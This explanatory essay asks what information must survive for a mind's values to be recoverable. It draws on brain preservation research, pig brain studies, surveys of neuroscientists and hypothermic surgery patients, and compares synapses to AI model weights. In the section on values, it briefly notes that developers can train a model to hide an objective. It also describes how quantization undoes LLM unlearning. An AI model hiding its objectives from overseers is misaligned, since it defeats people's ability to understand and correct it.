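# What information has to survive for a mind's values to be recoverable

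## What it means for a mind's values to be recoverable

A person's values are the lasting dispositions that determine which outcomes they prefer and pursue. These values show in what someone will give up money or comfort for, and in what they refuse to do whatever the reward. A mind's values are recoverable when a record of the mind holds enough information for others to work out what the values were, or to run the mind again with those values. The record might be a chemically preserved brain, a scan of one, or the saved files of an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

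People who study brain preservation cannot yet revive a preserved brain to check whether such records are intact, so they argue from what neuroscience has established about the parts of a brain that carry memory and character. AI developers face a similar question when they retire a model, or when they investigate one that has behaved badly and need files that somebody may have deleted. The question applies to both because experience shapes a brain, and training shapes a model, by changing a physical structure that outlasts the activity running through it. However, developers can copy a model's files exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.

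### The parts of brains and models

A nerve cell receives signals on its branches, the dendrites, and sends its own along a fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another, and the connectome is the map of which nerve cells connect to which, and through which synapses. Aurelia Song, who runs the preservation company Nectome, estimates in a 2026 essay that a human brain has about 250 trillion synapses. Each fills roughly half a femtolitre (a femtolitre is a millionth of a billionth of a litre), and learning often doubles or halves its size. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so a connectome that left out their sizes would omit part of what the brain has learned.

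The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs that turn input into output through many multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine the output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, and the version it starts from is called the base model. Weights resemble synapse strengths in that both hold the lasting effects of past learning, but a weight is a single number that a computer can read exactly, whereas a synapse is made up of about a million proteins.

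A running model also depends on its deployment state, which is everything outside the weights that shapes its behaviour: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, stored memory, tools and numerical settings. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing academic papers and regulatory documents. They define a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the layout of the computation), and a system as the model plus other components, such as an interface for input and output. Under these definitions, an operator's instructions are part of the system, while fine-tuning changes the model itself.

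### Goals without an assumption of consciousness

"Values" in this sense also applies to AI systems, though their values are usually called "goals". The term does not assume that the system has an inner life. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, which represents the present temperature and aims at 70 degrees, whether or not it has a mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) appeals to the standard theory of desire, on which a desire depends on a motivational structure and need not ever be conscious. A reader who rejects that theory can still ask which outcomes a system steers towards, which is all the argument here requires.

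A mind's values are lasting attitudes, which it holds even when they aren't active. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France and still loves their children. Chalmers distinguishes these standing attitudes from those active at a given moment. He locates the standing ones in a network's weights and the active ones in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. On this view, the weights are the first place to look for a model's goals.

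The weights may not be the only place where a model's values are stored. In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user converses with a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's thread of memory, and that this entity, rather than the abstract model, has something like desires. If so, one set of weights supports a large family of agents, whose values may differ with their deployment states. Anyone who wants to preserve "the model's values" would first have to decide which of these agents' values to preserve.

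### What a record can be good for

A record may help answer three separate questions: what a mind's values are, where they came from, and whether the mind can run with them again. We could learn what a person's values are from a complete and honest list, but not how their upbringing produced them, and nobody could revive the person from it. A checkpoint, with the software to run it, can restore a model with its goals intact even if its owner doesn't know what they are. An investigator who wants to find out why the model has those goals may need its training record (the data, code, settings, random seeds, reward signals and checkpoints used to produce it).

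Three further terms describe how well a record captures a mind's values. Values are *preserved* when minds with different values leave different records, whether or not anyone can yet read the difference. They are *readable* when someone can work them out from the record with available methods. They are *restorable* when the record is enough to run the mind, or a faithful copy, with those values again. Values must be preserved to be readable or restorable, since no method can get different answers from identical records. But they can be preserved without being readable or restorable. Song recalls the monks who used animal hides and glue to try to open the Herculaneum scrolls, which Vesuvius had carbonised. They failed but kept the scrolls, and the text survived until people could read it with CT scanners and computers.

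As Chalmers recounts, David Lewis imagined in 1974 an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man named Karl and must derive Karl's beliefs and desires from them. The example illustrates the difference between preservation, which is whether the available facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires, and readability, which is whether the interpreter can work them out.

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle applied the same distinction to death in 1992. By his criterion, which *Information-Theoretic Death* restates, a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are too disrupted to be recovered even in principle. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. Cremation destroys the corresponding structures in the brain.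 Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation fixes a brain chemically and then stores it cold without ice, in the hope that enough of those structures survive for the person to be recovered.

### Song's test of a preservation method

Merkle's criterion defines when a person is lost, but it gives little help in judging a particular preservation method before revival exists. Song offers a test that treats the method as a function, with a person as input and their preserved remains as output. The method is adequate if people who differ in a meaningful way always leave physically different remains. Mathematicians call a function *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs.

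Whether a mind's values are recoverable depends on which differences are meaningful. Song counts two people as behaviourally distinct if an observer can fairly reliably tell them apart, by questions or other observations. The distinction must be stable, repeatable and last longer than 24 hours. Song has memorised a 26-character passphrase. An otherwise identical copy who remembered one letter differently would be behaviourally distinct, because only one of them could open the password manager. A copy who had just drunk coffee would not be distinct, because the caffeine wears off within the day.

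Strictly speaking, the laws of physics preserve information, so even cremation would pass the test if light and heat escaping into space counted as remains. Song therefore requires the information to stay within a reasonably accessible boundary around the person. The test also needs true premises, because someone who is wrong about which parts of the brain carry memory could approve a method that loses it. Song thinks Nectome's method passes, but admits to being biased in its favour.

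### From whole minds to values

Song's test protects everything that shows in lasting behaviour. Values are only a part of that, so a narrower test will do. Write f(x) for the record that a method makes of mind x, and V(x) for that mind's values. The record preserves values if, for any two minds x and y that might have been the source,

if f(x) = f(y), then V(x) = V(y).

A mind's values are recoverable from a record if any two minds that leave the same record have the same values. Each possible record then goes with exactly one set of values, so a rule for getting from record to values exists even if nobody knows it.

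Information theory gives the equivalent condition H(V | record) = 0, where H(V | record) is the average uncertainty about the values, in bits, that remains for someone who has the record and unlimited time to study it. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a finite list of candidate minds, each with some chance of being the source, H is zero if minds with different values never produce the same record. If two such minds can produce the same record, its holder cannot tell which values were the true ones, and H is above zero. This condition also covers accidents in storage, which may cause the same mind to leave any of several records.

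A mind can pass this test without surviving whole. A method that erased only Song's passphrase would fail the original test but pass this one. The same is true of a method that kept only a perfect list of a person's values, so passing is little evidence that the person could be restored. The 24-hour rule also looks too short for values. A week of grief makes a person behaviourally distinct, but few of us would say their values had changed. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to the goals of AI models, because developers can train a model to hide an objective.

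A record can also pass the test and be unreadable. Song accepts that the test would admit a method that encrypts its input. That is right for a fixed cipher, because different originals become different scrambled files, and the values are preserved for anyone who finds the key. But if the method scrambles each file with a fresh random key as long as the file, then destroys the key, any scrambled file could have come from any original, and the record holds no information about the values. Merkle (1994), in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compares a frozen brain to an encrypted message in which random heat motion acts as the unknown key. On that comparison, recovery depends on whether the brain holds enough repeated information to outweigh the noise.

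### Rounding, and what a second record can repair

For example, suppose a toy agent's only value is a number p between 0 and 1. It accepts any offer of at least p and refuses anything lower. An agent with p = 0.41 accepts an offer of 0.42, and an agent with p = 0.44 refuses it. If the record rounds p to one decimal place, it is 0.4 for both agents, and no future technology can tell them apart from that record alone. If all two-decimal values of p were equally likely beforehand, a record of 0.4 leaves ten candidates, from 0.35 to 0.44, and an uncertainty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

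Suppose next that the agent's machinery contains a second quantity that always equals 3p, and that the record keeps this too, again to one decimal place. For the first agent the second quantity is 1.23, which rounds to 1.2. For the other it is 1.32, which rounds to 1.3. The records are now (0.4, 1.2) and (0.4, 1.3), so they distinguish the two agents again. They do so even if nobody has noticed the factor of three, although a reader would need to know it to work out p. Values of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 for p all give (0.4, 1.2), which leaves about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. Whether that is a loss depends on what counts as a value. If the agent will never face a choice that depends on a difference of a hundredth, V should treat those three numbers as the same.

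In a brain, some quantities can be estimated from others. A synapse's strength depends on its AMPA receptors, protein channels through which most fast excitatory signals pass. These receptors have a half-life of about 30 hours, yet a synapse can stay stable for years because many other proteins keep replacing them in the right number. Song points out that the number of receptors could therefore be estimated from the amount of another protein, PSD-95, or from the synapse's size. If preservation destroyed one of these but spared the others, the synapse's strength might still be recoverable.

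Merkle relies on a broader kind of redundancy, knowledge of how healthy brains work. If damage leaves it unclear which of two cells an axon reached, researchers could simulate both wirings, feed them images, and keep the one whose output looks like that of a working visual cortex. This may well repair what all healthy brains have in common, but it helps much less with values, which differ between healthy brains. If both wirings produce a normal person but with different loyalties, researchers can't use knowledge of normal brains to tell which wiring is the original. The synaptic protein PSD-95 is better evidence because it comes from the same synapse in the same individual.

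Rounding has merged distinct AI models in practice. Engineers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied language models trained to forget particular texts. When the training method also protected general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding each weight to four bits raised that to 83%. The researchers argue that the training had changed the weights so little that the models before and after it rounded to nearly the same numbers.

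Small changes do not always vanish like this. If you add 0.03 to each of a thousand numbers spread evenly between rounding boundaries, then round to one decimal place, about three hundred of them come out 0.1 higher, so the average shift is still 0.03. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces the severe failures to earlier rounding, while the models were being trained to forget. Widely used training programs stored the weights in a 16-bit format that rounded away small updates, so 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. The changes that did register were concentrated in weights near zero, where coarse four-bit rounding erases them. When the researchers changed only the rounding rule used in training, so that small updates survived on average, the return of forgotten text after one kind of four-bit compression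 fell by about 92%. In that comparison, they stopped training before the models had forgotten too much.

Both studies concern memorised knowledge, and goals may be stored differently in the weights. But fine-tuning that changes a model's goals can also change many weights only slightly. A developer who keeps only a four-bit copy instead of the full-precision checkpoint cannot assume that those changes survive.

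## Pig brains preserved after cardiac arrest

Nobody can copy a brain before preserving it, so any detail lost during the procedure cannot be recovered. Researchers have preserved rabbit, rat and pig brains using aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation and examined samples under electron microscopes to see how much detail survives. In the best-preserved brains, the connections between neurons appear to have survived. This is strong evidence about structure but only indirect evidence about memory or character, because nobody has yet read either from a brain preserved this way.

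### Fixation first, then cold

In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), Song describes developing the method by combining two techniques with opposite weaknesses. Neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly with aldehydes, the family of chemicals that includes glutaraldehyde, but they had no plan for keeping it intact for a century. Cryonicists, who store the dead at low temperatures in the hope of revival, could keep a brain cold indefinitely, but they damaged it with cryoprotectants, the antifreeze chemicals that stop ice from forming. Cryoprotectants pass slowly from the blood vessels into the brain, and meanwhile water leaves the cells, which shrivel.

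A surgeon first connects a pump to the circulation and flushes out the blood, a step called blood washout, which leaves the vessels open for the fixative. The pump then sends in the fixative, which bonds neighbouring proteins together. This stops the enzymes that would digest a dying cell and holds the tissue in shape.

Next the operator adds cryoprotectant, raising the concentration over hours because a faster increase would crush the cells. Fixation keeps the tissue from decaying in that time. But a slow increase was not enough to get the cryoprotectant past the blood–brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, and Song spent much of the nine months of development on that problem.

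The last step is cold storage. In the original version, Song cooled the brain until it vitrified, meaning its liquid turned to glass without forming ice. Nectome now plans to store whole bodies at −32 °C, where the cryoprotectant keeps the tissue from freezing. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), the company's researchers estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% over roughly 6,000 years at about −35 °C. This estimate is a projection from chemical stability, and no experiment has tested it over such a period.

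### The 2018 prize

The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and launched a prize, partly because he was dissatisfied with the pictures that cryonics organisations were publishing. These were single frames of badly dehydrated tissue, and nobody could tell from them whether the brain was traceable, meaning that each nerve fibre could be followed to its synapses. A donor provided $100,000, and Hayworth required the preserved brain to be traceable and very likely to last at least a hundred years. Preserving the brain of a small mammal such as a rabbit could win a lesser award, and preserving that of a large mammal such as a pig would win the whole prize. On its results page, *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the foundation asks for the pattern of synaptic connectivity, so the rule did not require measuring the strength of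 the connections.

Song developed the method on rabbits, adapted it to pigs in a day, and published it in 2015 (under an earlier name) with Greg Fahy of the company 21st Century Medicine. The team won the small-mammal prize, which Gizmodo reports was worth $26,735, and then the large-mammal prize in 2018.

The judging was stricter than ordinary peer review, in which referees see only what the researchers send them. Hayworth flew to Song's laboratory and spent three days watching Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm a rabbit and a pig. Hayworth sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever they were out of sight, then personally cut and imaged them at the Janelia Research Campus. The microscope used there shaves a thin layer off the sample with a beam of ions, photographs the fresh surface, and repeats. This produces a three-dimensional stack of images with a resolution of 8 or 16 nanometres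 (billionths of a metre), fine enough to follow fibres to synapses about 100 nanometres wide.

No one can image a whole pig brain at that resolution, so Hayworth chose many samples at random from different regions. Random sampling can reveal widespread poor preservation but may miss a small area of it. If a tenth of a brain were badly preserved, ten independent samples would all miss it about a third of the time. Hayworth and a second judge, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the image stacks and agreed that Song had won. The foundation released all the images and data, so anyone can trace the neurons and check the verdict.

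To preserve the winning brains, Song's team anaesthetised each animal and switched its circulation directly from the heart to the pump, so the brain hardly went without flow. A human patient could not have had this advantage, because the procedure itself killed the animal and end-of-life laws do not allow anyone to do the same to a person. Nectome was already taking deposits at the time, and Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reported that by April 2018 it had raised more than $200,000 from people who wanted the procedure. The MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after MIT Technology Review described how Nectome was promoting its technology.

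### Starting after death

Song then spent years adapting the method to begin after legal death. Under the new plan, a terminally ill person takes prescribed medication in a jurisdiction that permits assisted dying, and surgeons start once the law allows. But the brain's small vessels become harder to flush with every minute without blood flow. Fixative cannot reach cells beyond a blocked vessel, so those cells keep decaying.

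The team tested the new protocol on pigs, whose hearts, blood vessels and brains resemble ours. *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a 2026 preprint whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, reports the results. According to *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026), a New Scientist report that John Clark shared on a mailing list, the researchers put a tube into the heart about ten minutes after cardiac arrest, then flushed out the blood and pumped in preservatives. In early attempts, flushing began about 18 minutes after death, and the cells showed clear damage. When the team cut the delay to just under 14 minutes, the neurons and synapses looked excellent.

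The preprint's abstract describes the resulting whole brains as traceable, based on light microscopy and three-dimensional electron microscopy. Light microscopy covers much more tissue than electron microscopy and can show that fluid reached it, but it cannot follow the finest fibres. The claim about whole brains is therefore an inference from samples, as it was in 2018. The samples New Scientist describes came from the brain's outermost layer, a narrower part of the brain than was sampled in 2018.

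According to the abstract, blood washout must also begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, trace this number to three animals. The team preserved one pig well after 13.8 minutes without blood flow and failed with two others, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. Fourteen minutes is therefore roughly the longest delay that worked, in a single pig. The true limit could be anywhere up to 18 minutes or vary between animals, and the team may also have improved with practice.

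Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid moves through a brain after circulation has stopped. Longer delays were associated with poorer flow, but the reviewers found no consistent sharp threshold. Some teams got fluid through at least part of the brain after 30 or even 60 minutes, often by cooling the animal or giving it drugs that constrict blood vessels. But partial flow would not satisfy Hayworth's rule, because the parts the fluid didn't reach would be untraceable.

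Song's own posts give a limit of twelve minutes. That figure comes from experiments on rats, which may explain the difference. Nectome gives its customers the same figure. *Less Dead* (2026), the post in which Song announced advance sales, states that preservation has to start within twelve minutes of death. Song reports finishing the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes, which would leave some margin. Neither limit comes from experiments on human brains.

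The company also arranged an outside test on a rat. Andrew Critch, a cofounder of the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song give the animal a blood thinner and then simulate an assisted death. Song waited five minutes after the heart stopped, to represent the time surgery would take on a larger animal, and then began a nine-hour procedure. One half of the brain was kept overnight at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C. Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and sent them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and the two halves nearly identical in quality. Song estimates that twelve hours in the oven equals at least a week at room temperature, which is encouraging, but *Less Dead* promises customers months at room temperature.

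Critch's verdict led to a $550,000 investment in Nectome. Other outside checks are less independent than they were in 2018. Future Timeline credits Hayworth with an image of the pig tissue in the new preprint, and Song has asked Hayworth to take a large part in certifying Nectome's service. Two of the four people who wrote the review by Kalfus and colleagues also work at Nectome. These ties are a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the pig experiment, with more animals and with samples from deep in the brain, though they do not make the images wrong.

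### Human brains, and brains without fixative

The results in humans are much worse. Song perfused the body of a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, about 90 minutes after an assisted death, far sooner than emergency cryonics teams usually manage. Fluid had collected around the capillaries, the mesh of fine fibres between the cells was indistinct, and some regions had received no fixative. Hayworth examined images from one of the better regions and did not think they were traceable. Song reports having seen no better-preserved whole human brain, and says the other human brains Song preserved after an appreciable delay are not traceable either.

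A brain whose wiring can't be traced may still contain that wiring, because traceability depends on what a person or program can follow in today's images. But decay can also destroy the wiring, and nobody can tell from a blurred image whether it has. Song's policy is to assume the wiring is lost unless there is evidence that it survived, which seems right for a company that sells preservation.

Finding recognisable synapses is not enough either, because we can learn little about a circuit from a synapse without finding out which cells it joined. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes a case in which pathologists removed a woman's brain about 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. Synapses and their vesicles, the packets that hold chemical transmitters, were still visible, but the tissue around them was full of holes.

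A technician also cannot judge how well a brain is preserved by its general appearance. Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026), in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, added dehydrating agents to the fixative used on three human donors and a dog. The fluid seemed, by eye and on scans, to have spread through the brains adequately or better, but electron microscopy showed shrunken fibres and distorted membranes. A company that preserved a client would therefore need to examine samples with an electron microscope to know whether it had succeeded.

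Some researchers vitrify brain tissue without fixative, which leaves open the possibility that it could live again. Aldehyde fixation rules that out. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified and rewarmed slices of mouse brain, and also whole brains inside the skull. The hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, recovered some of its function for a short time. The researchers revived only tissue, not an animal that could show what it remembered.

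Shrinkage is again a problem in larger brains. In a 2026 preprint, Fahy's team described filling rabbit brains with a cryoprotectant mixture called M22, vitrifying and warming them, and only then fixing them for microscopy. The brains had no visible ice damage, but they had shrunk enough to distort and obscure their anatomy. Small samples of human cortex, taken after the whole brain was perfused with M22, contained dehydrated but mostly intact cells and synapses. When the researchers partly diluted the M22, the main cells of the cortex regained their normal shape.

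If shrinkage is reversible, it need not destroy any information. But a cell can regain a normal shape without all its synapses returning to their original partners, and memory depends on those connections. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of the preprint, raises further doubts. Some neurons looked "exploded". Fahy's team blames this on removing the cryoprotectant too quickly, but cites its own unpublished work for the remedy. The human samples came from one 73-year-old cancer patient, whose brain had been seriously injured by lack of blood flow before preservation began.

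### What fixation keeps and what it loses

Images of fixed brains show directly that fixation keeps synapses. In the rat brain that spent a night in the oven, the junction between two neurons is visible, along with the vesicles beside it and the remains of the cell's internal skeleton. Such images also show how large each synapse is, which gives some indication of its strength.

The evidence about molecules is less direct. Song says that the method retains virtually all proteins, nucleic acids and lipids, but acknowledges that single proteins can't be distinguished at the resolution of the rat images. The claim rests mainly on chemistry, since aldehydes bind proteins to their neighbours and should keep most of them in place. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) make the same distinction when they summarise the literature in *What are memories made of?* They write that researchers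 have shown that the method preserves the structural connectome, but only expect it to preserve the composition and layout of the molecules.

Laboratories often find a protein with an antibody that binds to it. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) notes that some molecules gradually lose the ability to bind antibodies when fixed tissue sits in fluid for years. These molecules may still be present, in which case the information is preserved but can no longer be read with that technique. This loss is a reason to combine fixation with cold storage.

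Fixation may also alter the structure slightly. Some comparisons with very rapid freezing, which locks tissue in place without chemicals, found that aldehydes introduce distortions. Later work found similar measurements with both techniques, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues conclude that the two give largely similar results. A distortion that affected all brains in the same way could still pass Song's test.

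Fixation does not preserve the brain's electrical activity. A living nerve cell uses energy to pump ions (charged atoms) across its membrane, and it signals by letting some of them flow back through channels. Fixation stops the pumps and channels, and the ions drift until their concentrations even out. It may therefore be impossible to tell from a fixed brain what the person was thinking when the fixative arrived. This loss matters for values only if lasting dispositions depend on uninterrupted activity. Patients have recovered with their memories intact after operations in which their brain activity stopped, which suggests that lasting dispositions do not depend on it.

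### What neuroscientists expect

Images of well-preserved synapses are good evidence about memory only if memories are stored in synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this between August and October 2024. They contacted 305 people who had published on engrams or closely related topics, and 4,125 people listed in the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They paid the engram researchers $75 and the conference group $20 for a completed survey. Among those with working addresses, 33 engram researchers (12.1%) and 279 people from the conference group (7.3%) responded. Only 230 of the 312 finished the survey.

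Because so few people replied, the percentages may not hold for neuroscientists in general. But the invitation described the survey as being about the neuroscience of memory and didn't reveal the specific questions, so enthusiasm for preservation is unlikely to have determined who replied.

The authors are not neutral either. Emil Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis is the preservation of people for possible revival). Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Andrew McKenzie, of Apex Neuroscience, develops methods of brain preservation. He also co-wrote the review by Kalfus and colleagues, whose other authors include Nectome staff.

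Of the participants, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that a static snapshot of an entire brain, molecules included, would in principle allow someone to read at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. A majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This is compatible with memories being stored mainly in connectivity and synaptic strengths, since the strength of a synapse may depend on molecules that a wiring diagram leaves out.

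When asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% of the scientists chose recordings of changing neural activity, 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 15.2% chose measurements of chemical and electrical gradients. Fixation destroys both activity and gradients, so for many of these scientists, losing the activity is a more serious worry than losing the gradients.

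The researchers then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation itself, telling participants to assume that it had worked perfectly. The median probability that a brain preserved this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%. The engram researchers, who were the specialists, gave a lower median (30%) than the conference group (50%), though there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. Participants also tended to guess that their colleagues would answer much as they did, so many may not know how divided their field is.

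Participants also answered two questions about whole brain emulation, a digital copy that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave like the original. Such a copy would have to act on the original's values as well as recall its past, so these answers are more relevant to values than those about decoding a memory. The median estimate of the chance that an emulation was possible in theory was 40% given a structural map of the individual's brain and recordings of activity only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% when the map came with recordings from the same individual's brain cells.

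Part of the 22-point rise may reflect participants' confidence in a better map, rather than the value of recording a brain before it dies. The question with recordings described the map as complete and detailed enough to include whatever stores memory. The other question mentioned only a detailed map, such as one from an advanced form of the preservation method.

Doctors are more sceptical. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), which McKenzie also co-authored, 334 US physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the probability that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough neural information for revival. This does not contradict the neuroscientists' higher figure, because revival is a more demanding standard than decoding one memory, and few physicians study how memories are stored.

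### From traceable tissue to a memory

Opinion matters here because nobody has done the decisive experiment, which would be to teach an animal something, preserve its brain, and have someone who does not know the lesson work it out from the tissue. Traceability would let that researcher establish which cells connect, but they would still have to find the synapses that changed during learning and know what the changes meant. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know which three-letter DNA sequences specify which building blocks of a protein, whereas neuroscientists have no agreed equivalent for memory.

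The scale of the task is another obstacle. According to the New Scientist report, scientists took seven years to map a small part of a mouse brain.

Hayworth now also runs Aspirational Neuroscience, which offers $100,000 for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still on offer when the group's panel met in 2025 (Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories*). Nobody has read a memory, or any trait such as a fear or a loyalty, from a brain preserved by Song's method.

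## Patients whose brain activity stopped, and patients whose character changed

Nobody can yet read a person's character from preserved tissue, so the best evidence about where the brain stores character comes from living patients. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, then rewarm them. If character depended on uninterrupted activity, these patients should wake up changed. By contrast, dementia, injury and some drugs can change a patient's character so much that their family no longer recognise it, even though the brain stays active.

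### Stopping the brain for surgery

Surgeons often have to stop the blood flow to repair the aortic arch, the stretch of the body's main artery that feeds the brain. At normal body temperature, this causes lasting brain damage within minutes. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, the surgical team therefore cools the patient to about 20 °C or lower, stops the circulation, operates, and slowly rewarms the patient. Chilled cells use less energy, so they survive longer without blood. *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery*, a review, reports that the brain's oxygen use falls by about 6–7% for each degree of cooling between 37 °C and 27 °C.

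Cooling also reduces the brain's electrical activity, which an electroencephalogram (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 109 patients. On average, the EEG broke up into bursts separated by silence at 24.4 °C and went flat at 17.8 °C. But only 60% of patients had a flat EEG by the time they had reached 18 °C or cooled for half an hour, and the EEG was reliably flat only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. A study of people who had this operation may therefore include some whose EEG never went flat.

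A flat EEG does not prove that every cell is silent, because scalp electrodes detect only the combined activity of many cells. Stecker's team also stimulated a nerve in the arm and followed the signal towards the brain. The response in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, disappeared at 21.4 °C on average, and the response at the top of the spinal cord disappeared at 17.3 °C. A few cells may still have fired in the coldest patients, but ordinary signals from the body were no longer reaching the cortex.

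During rewarming, the responses to stimulation returned first, then the bursts, and finally a continuous EEG. Stecker and colleagues found that the risk of neurological impairment after surgery was higher in patients whose continuous EEG returned only at a higher temperature, rising by a factor of 1.56 for each extra degree.

### Did the patients come back the same?

*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reported on people with mentally demanding jobs, who might be expected to notice even a small loss. The researchers mailed questionnaires to 45 patients who had undergone surgery with circulatory arrest at Yale-New Haven Hospital, and 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for 27 minutes on average and 54 minutes at most. The researchers also surveyed 21 patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest.

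Each patient, and someone who knew them well (usually their spouse), answered 21 questions about how the patient had changed. A score of 1 meant much worse, 3 meant not much change, and 5 meant much improved. The patients who had undergone arrest gave themselves an average of 3.01, and the comparison group gave themselves 3.09. The people who knew them gave an average of 3.00 for the arrest patients and 3.03 for the comparison group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

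This is good news about cognition, but the relatives' questionnaire wasn't designed to measure character. The researchers adapted it from the IQCODE, a questionnaire for detecting mental decline, and added some questions of their own. The version in PhEAST's *Important Information Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE)* (2022) asks relatives to think of situations in which the person has to use memory or intelligence. In their abstract, Percy and colleagues report results for overall function, work and memory, but not for honesty, kindness or any other character trait. A drastic change of personality would probably have lowered the work score, but a woman whose husband had become slightly less affectionate might have had nowhere on the form to say so. Sixteen of the 45 patients also never replied, and an average close to 3 can include some people who got better and others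 who got worse.

Formal tests reveal more damage than the questionnaires did. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* (Chau, Friedman and colleagues) compared patients' test results before and after aortic surgery. It found deficits, some of them in memory, in 11 of the 29 patients who had undergone arrest (38%) and 13 of the 33 who had not (39%), so heart surgery itself may do most of the harm. *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults* (Reich, Uysal and colleagues, 1999) found that 25 minutes or more of arrest predicted poor memory and poor fine movement at the later follow-up. It tested 149 people before surgery but only 77 at that follow-up. With samples this small, chance could account for much of the disagreement between the studies.

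Memory tests of this kind mostly measure how well a patient takes in new material and recalls it. A poor score suggests that these abilities are impaired, but it doesn't show that the patient has lost older memories, such as that of their own wedding. The case report *Neuropsychological consequences of circulatory arrest with hypothermia* describes a patient whose EEG was absent for a long time during surgery. Afterwards, the patient did remarkably well on everything except delayed word recall and a timed test of joining symbols in order.

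Some very recent memories probably do depend on brain activity. In 1999, Anna Bågenholm was trapped under ice after a skiing accident. Her heart stopped and her temperature fell to 13.7 °C. She recovered almost completely, but lost some short-term memory. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, think that recalling such memories relies on unstable states of brain cells, which current preservation methods are unlikely to keep. A resolution made on the morning of an operation might therefore be lost, but a value that has guided someone for twenty years should survive.

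A cooled brain also keeps all its molecules, including its proteins, receptors and hormones. Cold slows the chemistry, but the molecules can work again when the brain warms up. The surgical patients are therefore evidence against only one hypothesis, that memory and character require continuous brain activity. Their cases don't show which of the surviving structures matter, so they don't support a proposal to keep a brain's wiring and discard its molecules.

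### Character that changes while the brain keeps running

Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through the front of his head. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) opens by recalling that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Later writers embellished the story, and the original medical record is limited.

A patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, is better documented. He was an accountant who lost part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle region of the frontal lobes, when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could reason normally about moral problems on paper. He had been dependable before the operation, but afterwards he lost his savings in a business venture that others had warned him against,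 couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice.

At least some of EVR's values had changed, not only his ability to act on them, because what a person pursues is part of their values. A record of his stated opinions might not have shown this change, since he could have given much the same answers before and after surgery.

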